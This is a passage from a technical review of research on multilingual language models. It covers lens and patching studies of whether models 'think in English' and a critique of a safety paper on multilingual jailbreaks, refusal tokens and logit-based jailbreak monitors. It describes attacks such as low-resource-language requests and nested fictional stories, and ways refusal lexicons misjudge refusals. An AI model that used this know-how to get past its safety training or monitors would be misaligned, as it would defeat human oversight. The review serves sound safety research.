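The study covers two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and only four layers in each. Most of its lenses use 100 texts, a tenth of the number that Gurnee and colleagues recommend. One reason is computing time, since fitting a Jacobian lens for Qwen took about 11 hours on one graphics processor with 100 texts, and He and colleagues estimate 110 hours for 1,000. With 300 texts, fewer prompts split into Latin and Chinese script, so larger corpora might reduce the effect. A corpus in a single language is also an extreme case, so we cannot tell from the results how much the top tokens would change if the share of Chinese in a mixed corpus rose from, say, 2% to 10%.

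The language of a fitted lens's top token depends partly on the texts used to fit the lens. A paper that reports "English in the middle layers" from a fitted lens should at least name the languages in the fitting corpus. A stronger test would decode the same hidden states with two lenses for each of two languages, as He and colleagues did for Ministral. If "London" is still the top token with a Chinese lens, the claim that English appears in the middle layers is much more convincing.

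The plain logit lens doesn't require choosing a corpus, and Bayazit and colleagues have compared it with tuned lenses for this purpose. It is still not neutral, because the unembedding matrix was trained on mostly English text and can favour tokens with longer rows, as it favoured "flower" over "fleur" in the three-token example. We can fit a lens on a different corpus to see which tokens stay on top, but we can't vary the unembedding matrix in the same way without changing the model's output.

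## Whether English tokens mean that the model computes in English

The logit lens alone can't show why the middle layers of Llama-2 decode to "flower" on the flower prompt. The model may be translating from French into English and then into Chinese, but at least two other explanations fit the same readout. To narrow down the explanations, researchers have classified hidden states by language without decoding them, or changed the states and recorded the effect on the model's answer.

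### Three explanations of the same readout

According to the translation explanation, the model turns "fleur" into an English word, works with that word, and translates the result into Chinese at the end.

Wendler and colleagues prefer a shared-concept explanation. They suggest that the middle layers represent a language-neutral concept, along with the context and the language of the answer. Because the model was trained on so much English, the rows for English words lie closer to these concepts than the rows for Chinese words do. The last layers then turn the concept into a word of the target language and drop whatever is irrelevant to the next token. English is still a pivot in this account, but a semantic one, since the model need not represent any English word internally.

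The lens-bias explanation is that the English tokens come from the decoding. The hidden state may already lean towards Chinese, but the unembedding matrix ranks English words too high.

In an invented example, the first number of a state measures how strongly it represents a flower. The second is negative for English, positive for Chinese and 0 for neither. The row for "flower" is (3, −1) and the row for 花 is (2, 1), so the English row responds more strongly to the concept. With only these two tokens, and without normalisation, the lens gives:

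| Explanation | State in a middle layer | "flower" | 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (2, −2) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Shared concepts | (2, 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Lens bias | (2, 0.5) | 73% | 27% |

If later layers change the state to (2, 2), 花 has the highest probability, 88%, in all three cases. The shared-concept and lens-bias explanations overlap, since both assume that English rows respond more strongly to a concept. They differ in whether the state is neutral or already leans towards the target language.

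The explanations imply different results in other experiments. If the model translates into English, any reliable method should find English in its middle states. If it uses shared concepts, states from different languages should become similar, and researchers should be able to change the concept without changing the output language. If the lens is biased toward English, methods that bypass the unembedding matrix should find less English, and changing a state along English directions should have no special effect on the answer.

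### Classifying hidden states without decoding them

Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with a probe that never uses the unembedding matrix. At each layer, they collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a Gaussian to each language's states. This is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$. Together, the clouds form a Gaussian mixture. The probe then compares how well each cloud fits a new state $h$:

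$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

Suppose the states had only one dimension, with French centred at 1, English at 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A state at 1.5 would then get a probability of 73% for French and 27% for English.

The study covers up to 12 models and 27 languages. On knowledge questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the mixture probe did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The mixture probe favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

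A tuned lens, fitted on equal amounts of text in all 27 languages, also shifted probability towards the question's language. This doesn't settle whether the model computes in English, because a tuned lens can hide an English stage. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason.

The results also depend on how multilingual a model is. Bayazit and colleagues measured this by the model's accuracy on INCLUDE, the benchmark that supplied the questions. For comparison, GPT-2 scored 26.2%.

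| Model | Accuracy | What the mixture probe found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | sometimes English, sometimes another language ahead of the question's language |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | one language clearly ahead in nearly every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | a marked but temporary rise of English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | other languages ahead of the question's language, but almost never English |

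Lens bias can't easily explain the rise of English in Aya-23, because the probe doesn't decode anything. But in Apertus, both methods gave English little probability in the late layers. Multilinguality doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since OLMo-2 keeps its languages apart through nearly all layers, while the less multilingual Llama-2 mixes them early.

For OLMo-2 and Apertus, the researchers also tested ten checkpoints, saved between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the mixture probe clearly separated the languages from the earliest checkpoint onward. With the lens, a clear leading language developed over the first 20–30% of training, and confident readings of a language other than the text's slowly became more common. In Apertus, both methods changed sharply between 20% and 40% of training. The two methods rarely agreed on the leading language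 at any stage, especially for Apertus. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, had little systematic effect on the amount of English, although its data is often less multilingual than the pretraining data.

Nobody can observe the latent language, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, if either is. The mixture probe's French cloud at layer 20 consists of the states that French text produces at that layer. If the model had translated all of this text into English by then but kept some trace of the original language, the probe could still label the states French. A low English score from the mixture probe is therefore weaker evidence against translation than it seems.

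### Changing the concept and the language separately

In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and look at the final answer, so they don't have to decide how to label the state. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the translation prompts from the Llama-2 study.

One of their examples uses two prompts, each with five solved translations before the actual task. The source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, so the answer is "libro". The target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese, so the answer is 柠檬. A patch at layer 14 works as follows:

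1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state of its last token after layer 14.
2. Run the target prompt up to the same layer and replace the state of its last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Read the probabilities of "lemon" and "book" in both Chinese and Italian from the last layer.

The model outputs "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The copied state carried over the output language but not the concept. The remaining layers can still get the concept from the French word, because they attend to the earlier positions of the target prompt.

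Dumas and colleagues repeated this at every layer of Llama-2-7B with 200 pairs of prompts. When they patched before layer 12, the answer stayed 柠檬. From layer 12 to about 16, the typical answer was "limone". At later layers it was "libro", so the copied state now determined both the language and the concept. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, at least on this task. A parallel study they cite found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

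At layer 12, the last position of Llama-2-7B already contains usable information about the target language. The English word becomes probable in the lens only at about layer 16, midway through the network. So when the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers, the model may already have determined the language of its answer. The lens mostly doesn't show the language information until later layers turn it into a Chinese token.

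The order of the two changes leaves open what form the concept takes. It could be independent of language, or the model could hold a specifically French concept of a lemon and apply a procedure specific to French and Chinese. To test this, the researchers ran prompts that translated "book" between various languages and averaged the states at the last token of the word. They then inserted this average at the French word for "lemon" in the target prompt. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese, and did so better than with a state from a single prompt. If the concept were inseparable from its language, the average should have been an unusable mixture. The finding held in six other models, including Llama-2-70B, Qwen 1.5 and Aya-23. In another experiment, a model could write a definition of an averaged concept.

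This experiment is good evidence that languages share concepts, and it doesn't rely on the logit lens. It is less clear that the concepts are neutral between languages. If Llama-2 turned every non-English word for "book" into the English one, the states would also share a representation, and their average would also be usable. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a separate procedure for each pair of languages than against English as the common form.

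### When English and the target language take effect

Qian and Scherrer used patching on whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

A patch like this could transfer the sentence's content or just the instruction to write English. The researchers therefore compared the matching state with three substitutes: the state from a different sentence, the average over all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and failing runs, which they added to the existing state. They scored the outputs by how many character and word sequences they shared with the correct English translation.

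In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, the matching state improved the score by 28.5 points, and so did the state from a different sentence. The average state and the added difference did slightly better. So the switch to English did not depend on the particular sentence, and a single direction in hidden-state space was enough to cause it. At layer 17, the matching state did better than the state from another sentence, so content had begun to transfer. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy with the matching state rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the state from another question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

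Most other target languages took effect only around layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. English, content and target language took effect at layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen, and at layers 13, 14 and 24 in Llama. In Llama, English took effect gradually over several layers, and the matching sentence already had a small advantage at layer 13.

Gemma's logit lens readings on ordinary translation prompts changed at similar layers. The table combines readings for translations from English into Russian and into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian.

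| Layer | Effect of patching | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | output switches to English | Latin script 56%, English function words 1.2% (into Nynorsk) |
| 17 | content begins to transfer | Latin script 81% (into Nynorsk) |
| 22 | some other target languages take effect | English function words peak at 47% (into Nynorsk) |
| 24 | closely related target languages begin to separate | Cyrillic script 38% (into Russian) |
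| 33 | not relevant here | English function words 3% (into Nynorsk), Cyrillic script 97% (into Russian) |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, or another common language in Latin script, and replaces it later. Because the two methods agree, the English stage is probably not an artifact of the lens. But these prompts contain an English sentence to translate, which may account for some of the English. The patches show when a request for English takes effect, but they don't show that the model also represents English when someone asks for Russian.

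The 47% for function words is surprising, because Schut and colleagues rarely found English equivalents of function words in some of their models. The position probably matters, because the lens here reads the state just before the first word of a translation, where an English sentence could well start with "The" or "In". They looked for equivalents throughout a sentence.

The late layers for other languages also seem to contradict the Llama-2 patches, where Italian replaced Chinese from layer 12 on. However, Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of a single word, whereas Qian and Scherrer patched only the first step and then checked the language of the whole translation. Later tokens could still draw on the original request. Even at the best layer, Qian and Scherrer's patches switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in only 44% of translations and from Ukrainian to Russian in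 8%, compared with 68–94% for switches to English. Differences between the models and languages may also explain some of the discrepancy, so there is no single layer at which the output language is fixed.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tested two models in English, Chinese and Spanish, provides further evidence for an English default. Steering the output towards English was much easier than steering it away, and removing the vector for Chinese or Spanish reliably made the output revert to English. The paper suggests that the unembedding matrix and the model's internal pathways both favour English, so the late layers must suppress it. If so, English tokens in the middle layers may mean little more than that this suppression has not yet begun.

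This evidence is difficult to reconcile with literal translation. The English signal at layer 16 can't be an English version of the sentence, because a state from an unrelated sentence has the same effect. But from layer 17 until the target language replaces English, a state could contain both English and the content, and a model that composes its answer in English first would look much the same.

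### Intervening through the dominant language

The logit lens does not favour English in every model, as it might if the lens itself were biased towards English. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models with different dominant languages on sentences from Wikipedia. They weighted each decoded token by how typical it is of each language in a large web corpus. On Chinese text, the tokens decoded from the middle layers of the English-dominated Llama models were more typical of English than of Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle-layer tokens were more typical of Chinese, even on English text. In BLOOM, which has no dominant language, no language clearly stood out, and the top-ranked tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

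The lens therefore doesn't favour English in every model. It could still favour whichever language dominated a model's training, since that language also shaped the unembedding matrix.

Even so, sentences with the same meaning in English and Chinese had similar states in the middle layers of all these models, including BLOOM. A model can evidently share representations across languages even when the lens doesn't clearly show any one language. Wu and colleagues call the shared space a "semantic hub" and argue that the dominant language only makes it easier to read. The hub also includes computer code. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and", where the program needed another list item.

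To test whether such English tokens matter for the output, the researchers intervened on Llama-2 as it wrote calls to Python's `range` function. `range(5)` counts up to but not including 5, and `range(0, 5)` does the same with an explicit start. At layer 17, they added the unembedding row for "start" minus the row for "end" to the state after the opening bracket. A strong enough intervention changed up to 67% of 159 calls from the short form to the long one. The model wrote "0" rather than the word "start", so the intervention can't just have raised the probability of the token it added. Later layers must have used the English direction to work out what the code needed. This is strong evidence that English directions in the middle layers are not meaningless by-products of decoding.

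The corresponding experiment on Spanish and Chinese text is less convincing. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment using the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad", or between their Spanish or Chinese counterparts. Positive steering with English words raised the average sentiment of Chinese text only from 0.178 to 0.179, and steering with Chinese words lowered it to 0.153. The standard deviations across ten runs were about 0.03. For Spanish text, English words raised the average from 0.143 to 0.159, and Spanish words raised it to 0.175. Wu and colleagues nevertheless consider steering across languages consistently successful. The English topic vectors of Schut and colleagues are better evidence that English representations can influence text in other languages.

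### Shared and language-specific features

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a model different languages share. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a model's feed-forward networks. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and helps predict the output at that layer and later ones, and only a few features are active at a time. Researchers can therefore trace how features in different layers contribute to an answer.

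For each feature, the researchers calculated what share of the text sequences that activated it came from each of five languages, and then the entropy of these shares. They scaled the entropy so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and a feature equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in only two languages would score 0.43.

They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the data. In each model, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, so the middle layers relied mostly on features that several languages share. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but smaller models with four layers did not.

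Another model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese but no English, had scores that followed the same curve and peaked at layers 5 and 6. A model therefore doesn't need English to develop shared features, which is evidence against any claim that languages can share information only through translation into English. But a model trained mostly on English could still use it as its common form. As the share of English in the training data rose, the overlap between English features and those of other languages increased from 77% to 84%.

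A few features near the output, active on a large share of a language's tokens, largely determined the output language. Turning off one language's features and adding another's made the corresponding word in the new language rank much higher, although making it the top prediction usually took further changes. Dominant languages had fewer such features. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is a default that needs less explicit control, and the steering experiments indicate much the same for larger models.

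### Which explanations remain plausible

Each result counts mainly against one version of an explanation, and only for the models tested.

| Result | Models | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture probe finds less English than the lens | clearest in Llama-3.1 | translation, and taking the lens at face value |
| The mixture probe also finds a temporary rise of English | Aya-23-8B | lens bias as the whole explanation |
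| Averaged concepts remain usable | Llama-2 and five other model families | separate procedures for each pair of languages |
| An unrelated sentence can switch the output to English | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and, less cleanly, Llama-3.1-8B | the idea that the first English signal is a translated sentence |
| The middle layers favour Chinese | Baichuan-2 | a lens that favours English in every model |
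| English directions change Python code | Llama-2 | lens bias as the whole explanation |
| Shared features develop without English | one model with about 178 million parameters | translation into English as a requirement |

The evidence from Llama-2 best fits the view that the model uses shared concepts that lie close to English. Lens bias can't explain why English directions affect the code it writes, and literal translation doesn't fit well with states that mostly point away from any token. Apertus shows little English, at least in the late layers. Llama-3.1 is a harder case. Lens bias may account for a good part of its English readings, because the lens shows much more English than the mixture probe does, and He and colleagues found that the fitting corpus can change the language of the top token in other recent models.

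The evidence against translation is still indirect. A better test would use distinctions that English doesn't make. Spanish "saber" and "conocer" correspond to French "savoir" and "connaître", but both pairs usually become "know" in English. If a model translated single words through English, "know" wouldn't determine which French verb to produce. If patching in the state for "saber" reliably produced "savoir", and the state for "conocer" produced "connaître", the states would have to contain more than the English word, even if the lens showed "know" both times.

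## English safety tokens in the next-token distribution

In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a harmful request in English activates safety knowledge that goes largely unused when the same request is in Chinese or Swahili. They support this with attack tests, a list of next tokens for one request, and a count of English safety tokens across nine languages. The attack tests are informative about how models behave, but the token evidence is much weaker, partly because a refusal can begin with words other than English refusal words.

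### Attack success by prompt and answer language

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They used three settings: both the request and the answer in the target language, only the request in English, and only the answer in English. When the two languages differed, a short instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese" set the answer language. ChatGPT translated the answers into English, and an automatic classifier judged them. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

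| Model | Request | Answer | All | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | target language | target language | 7.50% | 2.08% | 5.17% | 18.79% |
| Llama 3 | English | target language | 5.38% | 1.93% | 2.59% | 13.00% |
| Llama 3 | target language | English | 1.68% | 1.19% | 0.86% | 2.89% |
| DeepSeek | target language | target language | 20.35% | 10.62% | 31.99% | 28.04% |
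| DeepSeek | English | target language | 14.98% | 5.97% | 22.79% | 27.10% |
| DeepSeek | target language | English | 5.54% | 5.31% | 6.80% | 4.05% |

The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and the medium-resource languages are Arabic, Korean and Thai. The high-resource languages are English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

A model could answer a harmful request in Javanese because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it hasn't learned to refuse in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failure to refuse is the main problem, since answers in low-resource languages stayed unsafe even when the request was in English. For Llama 3 in these languages, an English request lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 18.79% to 13.00%, while an English answer lowered it to 2.89%. For DeepSeek, an English request made almost no difference in these languages.

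The comparison includes only requests for which the model used the intended language in all three settings. The paper gives no counts, but Llama 3's percentages exactly match 672 high-resource, 116 medium-resource and 346 low-resource requests, or 1,134 of the 3,150 in MultiJail. If these counts are right, Llama 3's medium-resource rates represent six, three and one harmful answers, which are too few to interpret. Its low-resource rates represent 65, 45 and 10, so the large effect of answering in English is unlikely to be due to chance.

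Dropping so many requests could still have biased the comparison. For example, it excluded any request where the model ignored the instruction and refused in English. In another test in the paper, which covered the whole benchmark, an instruction to think and answer in English reduced Llama 3's low-resource rate from 25.1% to 5.40%. English answers therefore seem to be much safer even when no requests are dropped.

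### Training with English requests

The paper mainly proposes a training method, E-Proxy, which pairs English requests with an instruction to answer in another language and a fixed refusal in that language. Using fifty requests with each of ten answer languages gives 500 examples. The usual alternative is to translate the requests as well.

After this training, Llama 3's average attack success rate on requests in the target languages fell from 10.9% to 0.22%. Training on translated requests reduced it to 1.05%. The two methods differed more on the multiple-choice tests that Zhang and colleagues used to measure whether a model was still useful. In five languages other than English, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.2% with E-Proxy and to 25.2% with translated requests, about what guessing among four options would give. In a simulation with ten harmful requests, a single training step also changed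 the weights less when the requests were in English.

These results are good, but all the method's training answers are refusals, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether the trained model also refuses harmless requests that begin with "Please answer in Javanese". Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's success to the safety knowledge that English requests activate, and they cite the next-token lists as evidence. The training could also work for other reasons. For example, if a model represents requests similarly across languages, refusals learned from English requests could carry over without any English safety tokens.

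### One request in two languages

The example request is for a short social-media profile for someone with hateful views. Zhang and colleagues entered it once in English, with an instruction to answer in Chinese, and once in Chinese. For each version they list 13 candidates for the first token of the answer. "Sorry" and "Unable" appear only in the list for the English request. The candidates' values appear to be logits from the last layer.

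The lists give most tokens only as vocabulary numbers, so readers can't easily see what the two requests have in common. The highest number is 124,396, which fits Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. *Are Llama 3 and GPT-4 tokenizers the same?* (Macijauskas, 2024) found that the first 100,256 entries of Llama 3's vocabulary match those of GPT-4's, so we can decode numbers in that range with GPT-4's vocabulary. Token 37046, at the top of both lists, is 我, the Chinese word for "I".

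The table shows the tokens that matter most here. Each percentage is a token's share of the combined probability of the 13 listed tokens. The true probabilities are lower because the rest of the vocabulary also gets some.

| Token | Meaning | English request: logit | Share | Chinese request: logit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 我 (37046) | I | 17.42 | 78% | 16.09 | 46% |
| 不能 (54253) | cannot | 14.41 | 3.8% | 13.66 | 4.0% |
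| I | | 14.05 | 2.7% | not listed | |
| 对 (33764) | to, right | 13.05 | 1.0% | 14.41 | 8.6% |
| Sorry | | 11.74 | 0.27% | not listed | |
| 不 (16937) | not | 11.53 | 0.22% | not listed | |
| Unable | | 10.73 | 0.10% | not listed | |

The logit of "Sorry" is 5.68 below that of 我. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{Sorry})}{P(\text{我})} = e^{11.74 - 17.42} = e^{-5.68} \approx 0.003$$

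Sampling from this distribution would produce about three answers that begin with "Sorry" for every 1,000 that begin with 我. An illustration in the paper shows a similar gap for another harmful request, where 我 has a logit of 16.484 and "Sorry" has 11.391, so "Sorry" is about 0.6% as likely as 我. The illustration prints 我 as "æĪĳ", the characters that stand for its three bytes.

The Chinese word for "cannot" appears in both lists, at about 4% in each. For the English request, it is about 14 times as likely as "Sorry". The token 对 ranks higher for the Chinese request. It can begin an apology, 对不起 ("sorry"), but it is also a common word on its own. If we counted Chinese refusal words too, both versions of the request would show safety tokens.

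The lists don't establish that "Sorry" was less likely for the Chinese request. It is absent from that request's list of 13 tokens, but if the list is complete down to its last entry, which has a logit of 10.95, "Sorry" could have had any logit below that. A logit just below 10.95 would give it a share of almost 0.27%, the same as for the English request, so the difference could be large or almost zero.

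Zhang and colleagues also write that the Chinese request leads to harmful continuations, but a list of first tokens can't show this. An answer that begins with 我 could continue as 我不能 ("I cannot") or as 我是 ("I am"), a natural start for the profile the user asked for. Eight other tokens in the lists have numbers above 100,255, so they can't be decoded with GPT-4's vocabulary. One has a 20% share for the Chinese request. Decoding them with Llama 3's tokenizer could reveal more refusal words or ways to comply.

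### How refusals begin in different languages

We can find refusal words by looking at how models actually refuse, instead of choosing the words in advance. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. For each model and language, they selected the most frequent first tokens that were typical of answers to harmful requests. The table gives their results for five languages.

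| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I |
| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 |
| German | Es, Ich | Ich | Ich |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 |
| Yoruba | Mo | Mi, Emi | I |

Many of these tokens mean "I", such as Chinese 我, German "Ich" and Korean 저. Others begin an apology, such as Korean 죄, the start of 죄송합니다 ("I am sorry"), and German "Es", which is probably the start of "Es tut mir leid".

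Llama 3.1's typical refusal token in Chinese is 我 ("I"), which also tops both lists for its predecessor, Llama 3. It is therefore quite possible that Llama 3 was about to refuse both versions of the request. This isn't proof, because a first-person profile can also begin with 我. Wang and colleagues selected the token by comparing typical answers, and most harmless answers are not first-person profiles.

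"Sorry" isn't the typical opening in English either. In the English request's list, "I" is about ten times as likely as "Sorry", but Zhang and colleagues don't count "I" as a safety token. This is understandable, because "I" also begins many harmless answers, but it means that checking only the first token against their lexicon can miss a refusal that begins "I cannot".

Wang and colleagues turn their tokens into a refusal score. With $R$ for the set of refusal tokens,

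$$\text{score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} P(t) - \log \sum_{t \notin R} P(t)$$

The score is 0 when refusal tokens have half the probability, and positive when they have more. With the 13 tokens for the English request, the score is −5.6 if $R$ contains "Sorry" and "Unable", which looks like near-certain compliance. If $R$ contains only 我, the score for the same distribution is +1.3, which looks like a probable refusal.

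The Chinese request scores −0.2 with 我 ("I"), a Chinese refusal token, so the English request still scores higher, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. But 我 is a poor measure of refusal when the request is for a first-person profile. A request for instructions would be a better test because a compliant answer would be less likely to begin with "I".

In the Yoruba row, Llama 3.1's refusal token is "I", so the model probably switches to English when it refuses a Yoruba request. Such refusals were fairly rare, since Wang and colleagues found that the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba requests. An English safety token after a request in a low-resource language may therefore be the likely start of an English answer, which would not require a hidden English stage.

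### English safety tokens among the top 40

Zhang and colleagues ran their larger test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using harmful MultiJail requests in nine languages. They compared the translated requests with English requests that asked for an answer in the target language. They counted a request as eliciting English safety knowledge if any of the 40 highest-ranked next tokens was "cann", "cannot", "unable", "sorry" or "impossible", ignoring capitalization. For low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese, the English requests met this criterion about four times as often as the translated ones.

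You can infer very little about a token's probability from a hit. If the top token has 99%, the next 39 tokens share at most 1%, or about 0.026% each on average. A prompt can count as a hit whether "sorry" has a probability of 0.01% or 90%. If a Swahili refusal word has 90%, the prompt still counts as a miss unless one of the five English strings is also in the top 40.

The fourfold ratio also depends on the cut-off of 40. As $k$ grows, the share of prompts with a safety token in the top $k$ can only rise. When $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, the share is 100% for both kinds of request, so the ratio is one. A fourfold ratio at 40 doesn't imply the same ratio for the most probable token or the top five, so the paper's plot of the shares for different values of $k$ is better than a single cut-off.

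The main problem is that the requests with more English safety tokens were themselves in English. An English prompt probably makes many English words more likely, including "Here", "The" and "I". Zhang and colleagues say they checked the lexicon on random next-token predictions in several languages, but they report no hit rate for harmless requests, which would show how many of the hits are related to harm. Counting neutral English openings such as "Here" and "The" on the same prompts would also help. If these also became four times as common, the increase in safety tokens would mainly reflect the language of the prompt.

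The model may also ignore the instruction to answer in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes failed to use the requested language, so the researchers dropped such requests from the attack tests. This failure could be more common when the whole prompt is written in English and only the meaning of the instruction points to Swahili. "Sorry" would then rank high because the model is about to refuse in English. The top-40 test doesn't distinguish this case from one where the model goes on to refuse or comply in Swahili.

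The attack tests suggest that the token count exaggerates how much safer an English request makes these models' answers. Across the low-resource languages, English requests reduced Llama 3's attack success rate by only about a third, which is a much smaller gain than "four times as effective at eliciting safety knowledge" suggests. The two results don't have to match exactly, because the attack tests cover a filtered set of requests and include Bengali.

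### How common words enter safety lexicons

A five-word lexicon misses many refusals. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer one to track how models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Its method, Temporal Logit Observability, uses 26 English refusal entries and 21 compliance entries. The refusal list contains phrases such as "I can't" and "I have to refuse", but also single words such as "policy", "rules", "terms" and "illegal". The compliance list includes "Sure", "Step 1" and "You can".

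Some of the single words are common in harmless text. "Rules" could appear in an explanation of chess, and "terms" in one about a loan. The phrases add more common tokens. A next-token distribution covers single tokens, so the program splits each phrase and adds all the pieces to the lexicon, whatever their order. "I have to refuse" adds "have" and "to", and "Step 1" adds the digit 1. "Can" may end up on both lists, through "I can't" and "You can". If we counted a hit whenever any of these tokens reached the top 40, almost every English answer would count as a hit.

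Park and colleagues acknowledge that common pieces enter the lists this way. To reduce the effect, they average the ten highest logits in each list at each step of the answer and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average. They compare this margin with the margin on harmless requests. Five variations of the lexicon changed the accuracy of their predictions only slightly, so the common pieces don't seem to determine the result.

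The harmless requests turn out to be essential. The study covers four models and three types of jailbreak, and in all twelve combinations, the average margin before the first token was on the side of compliance. This was true even where only 5% of the attacks succeeded. Mistral shows how misleading the raw numbers can be:

| Attack on Mistral | Success rate | Margin, harmful requests | Margin, harmless requests | Difference |
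|---|---|---|---|---|
| long conversation that shifts the context | 5.0% | 4.51 | 5.25 | −0.74 |
| nested fictional story | 80.0% | 3.04 | 3.10 | −0.06 |

The model seems more likely to comply in the long conversation if we look only at the margin on harmful requests, even though nearly all attacks failed there. But compared with harmless requests in the same format, it leans more towards refusal in the long conversation, as we would expect.

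The harmless requests also have to use the same format as the harmful ones. Park and colleagues tested a simple rule that uses the margin to stop harmful answers early. It never stopped an answer to a plain harmless question, but it stopped 46.0% of answers to harmless requests written in the format of an attack. The harmless English requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would therefore need the same "Please answer in Swahili" instruction.

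The margin also separates successful attacks from failed ones better when averaged over the first five generated tokens than when measured only before the first. The average ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the margin before the first token and 50% for chance. By the fifth token, it is usually clear whether an answer that begins with "I" continues with "cannot".

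### A crossed comparison

An experiment on Chinese could separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of recognizing harm. It would cross harmful and harmless requests with English and Chinese prompts and with English and Chinese answers, which gives eight conditions. Zhang and colleagues' next-token lists cover two of these, harmful requests in English and in Chinese, both with an answer in Chinese.

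Suppose the top-40 test gave the following invented hit rates for the English lexicon:

| Prompt and answer | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, Chinese answer | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Chinese prompt, Chinese answer | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Harm raises the hit rate by ten percentage points in both languages, so the example gives no reason to think the English prompt makes the model more sensitive to harm, even though English prompts produce hits four times as often on harmful requests. If harmless English prompts had a hit rate of 5% instead, harm would raise the English rate by 55 points, and the case for an effect of English on safety would be much stronger.

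The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Match each harmful request with a harmless one of the same kind, such as a profile for a gardener instead of a hateful one. Translate both.
2. State the answer language in every prompt, in the language of the prompt. Otherwise only some of the prompts contain an instruction.
3. Build a refusal lexicon for each model and language from its answers to a separate set of requests, as Wang and colleagues did. Apply both lexicons in every condition.
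4. Record the total probability of each lexicon, the rank of its highest token, and the hit rate for several values of $k$, such as 1, 5, 10, 40 and 100.
5. Let the model finish its answers, and record their language and whether they are refusals.

If 我 ranks first, the list of first tokens doesn't show whether 不能 is likely to follow. To find out, we can add 我 to the prompt, read the distribution again and multiply the two probabilities, as Lim and colleagues did for answers of several tokens. If 我 has 70% and 不能 then has 90%, the probability of the opening 我不能 is 63%. If 不能 has only 2%, the probability of that opening is 1.4%, and the model is probably about to write the profile.

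The two lexicons can then distinguish between the main explanations. If an English prompt raises the probability of English refusal words equally on harmful and harmless requests, the effect comes from the language. If it raises that probability only on harmful requests, and the model then refuses in English, the English words are part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues' account would fit best if English prompts widened the gap between harmful and harmless requests even in the probability of Chinese refusal words, and the model answered in Chinese.

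## Whether safety tokens show that the model recognises harm or will refuse

Suppose the logit lens shows "Sorry" after layer 20 on a harmful request in Chinese. Each of these conclusions would need its own evidence: that the model has understood the request, that it represents the request as harmful, that it is preparing a refusal, and that it will refuse. A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and it can give a harmless answer because it misunderstood the request.

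### Whether the model understood the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models that could fetch a web page before answering on 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. To check whether the models understood the requests, they also presented them without web access and asked the models to summarise the user's goal in English.

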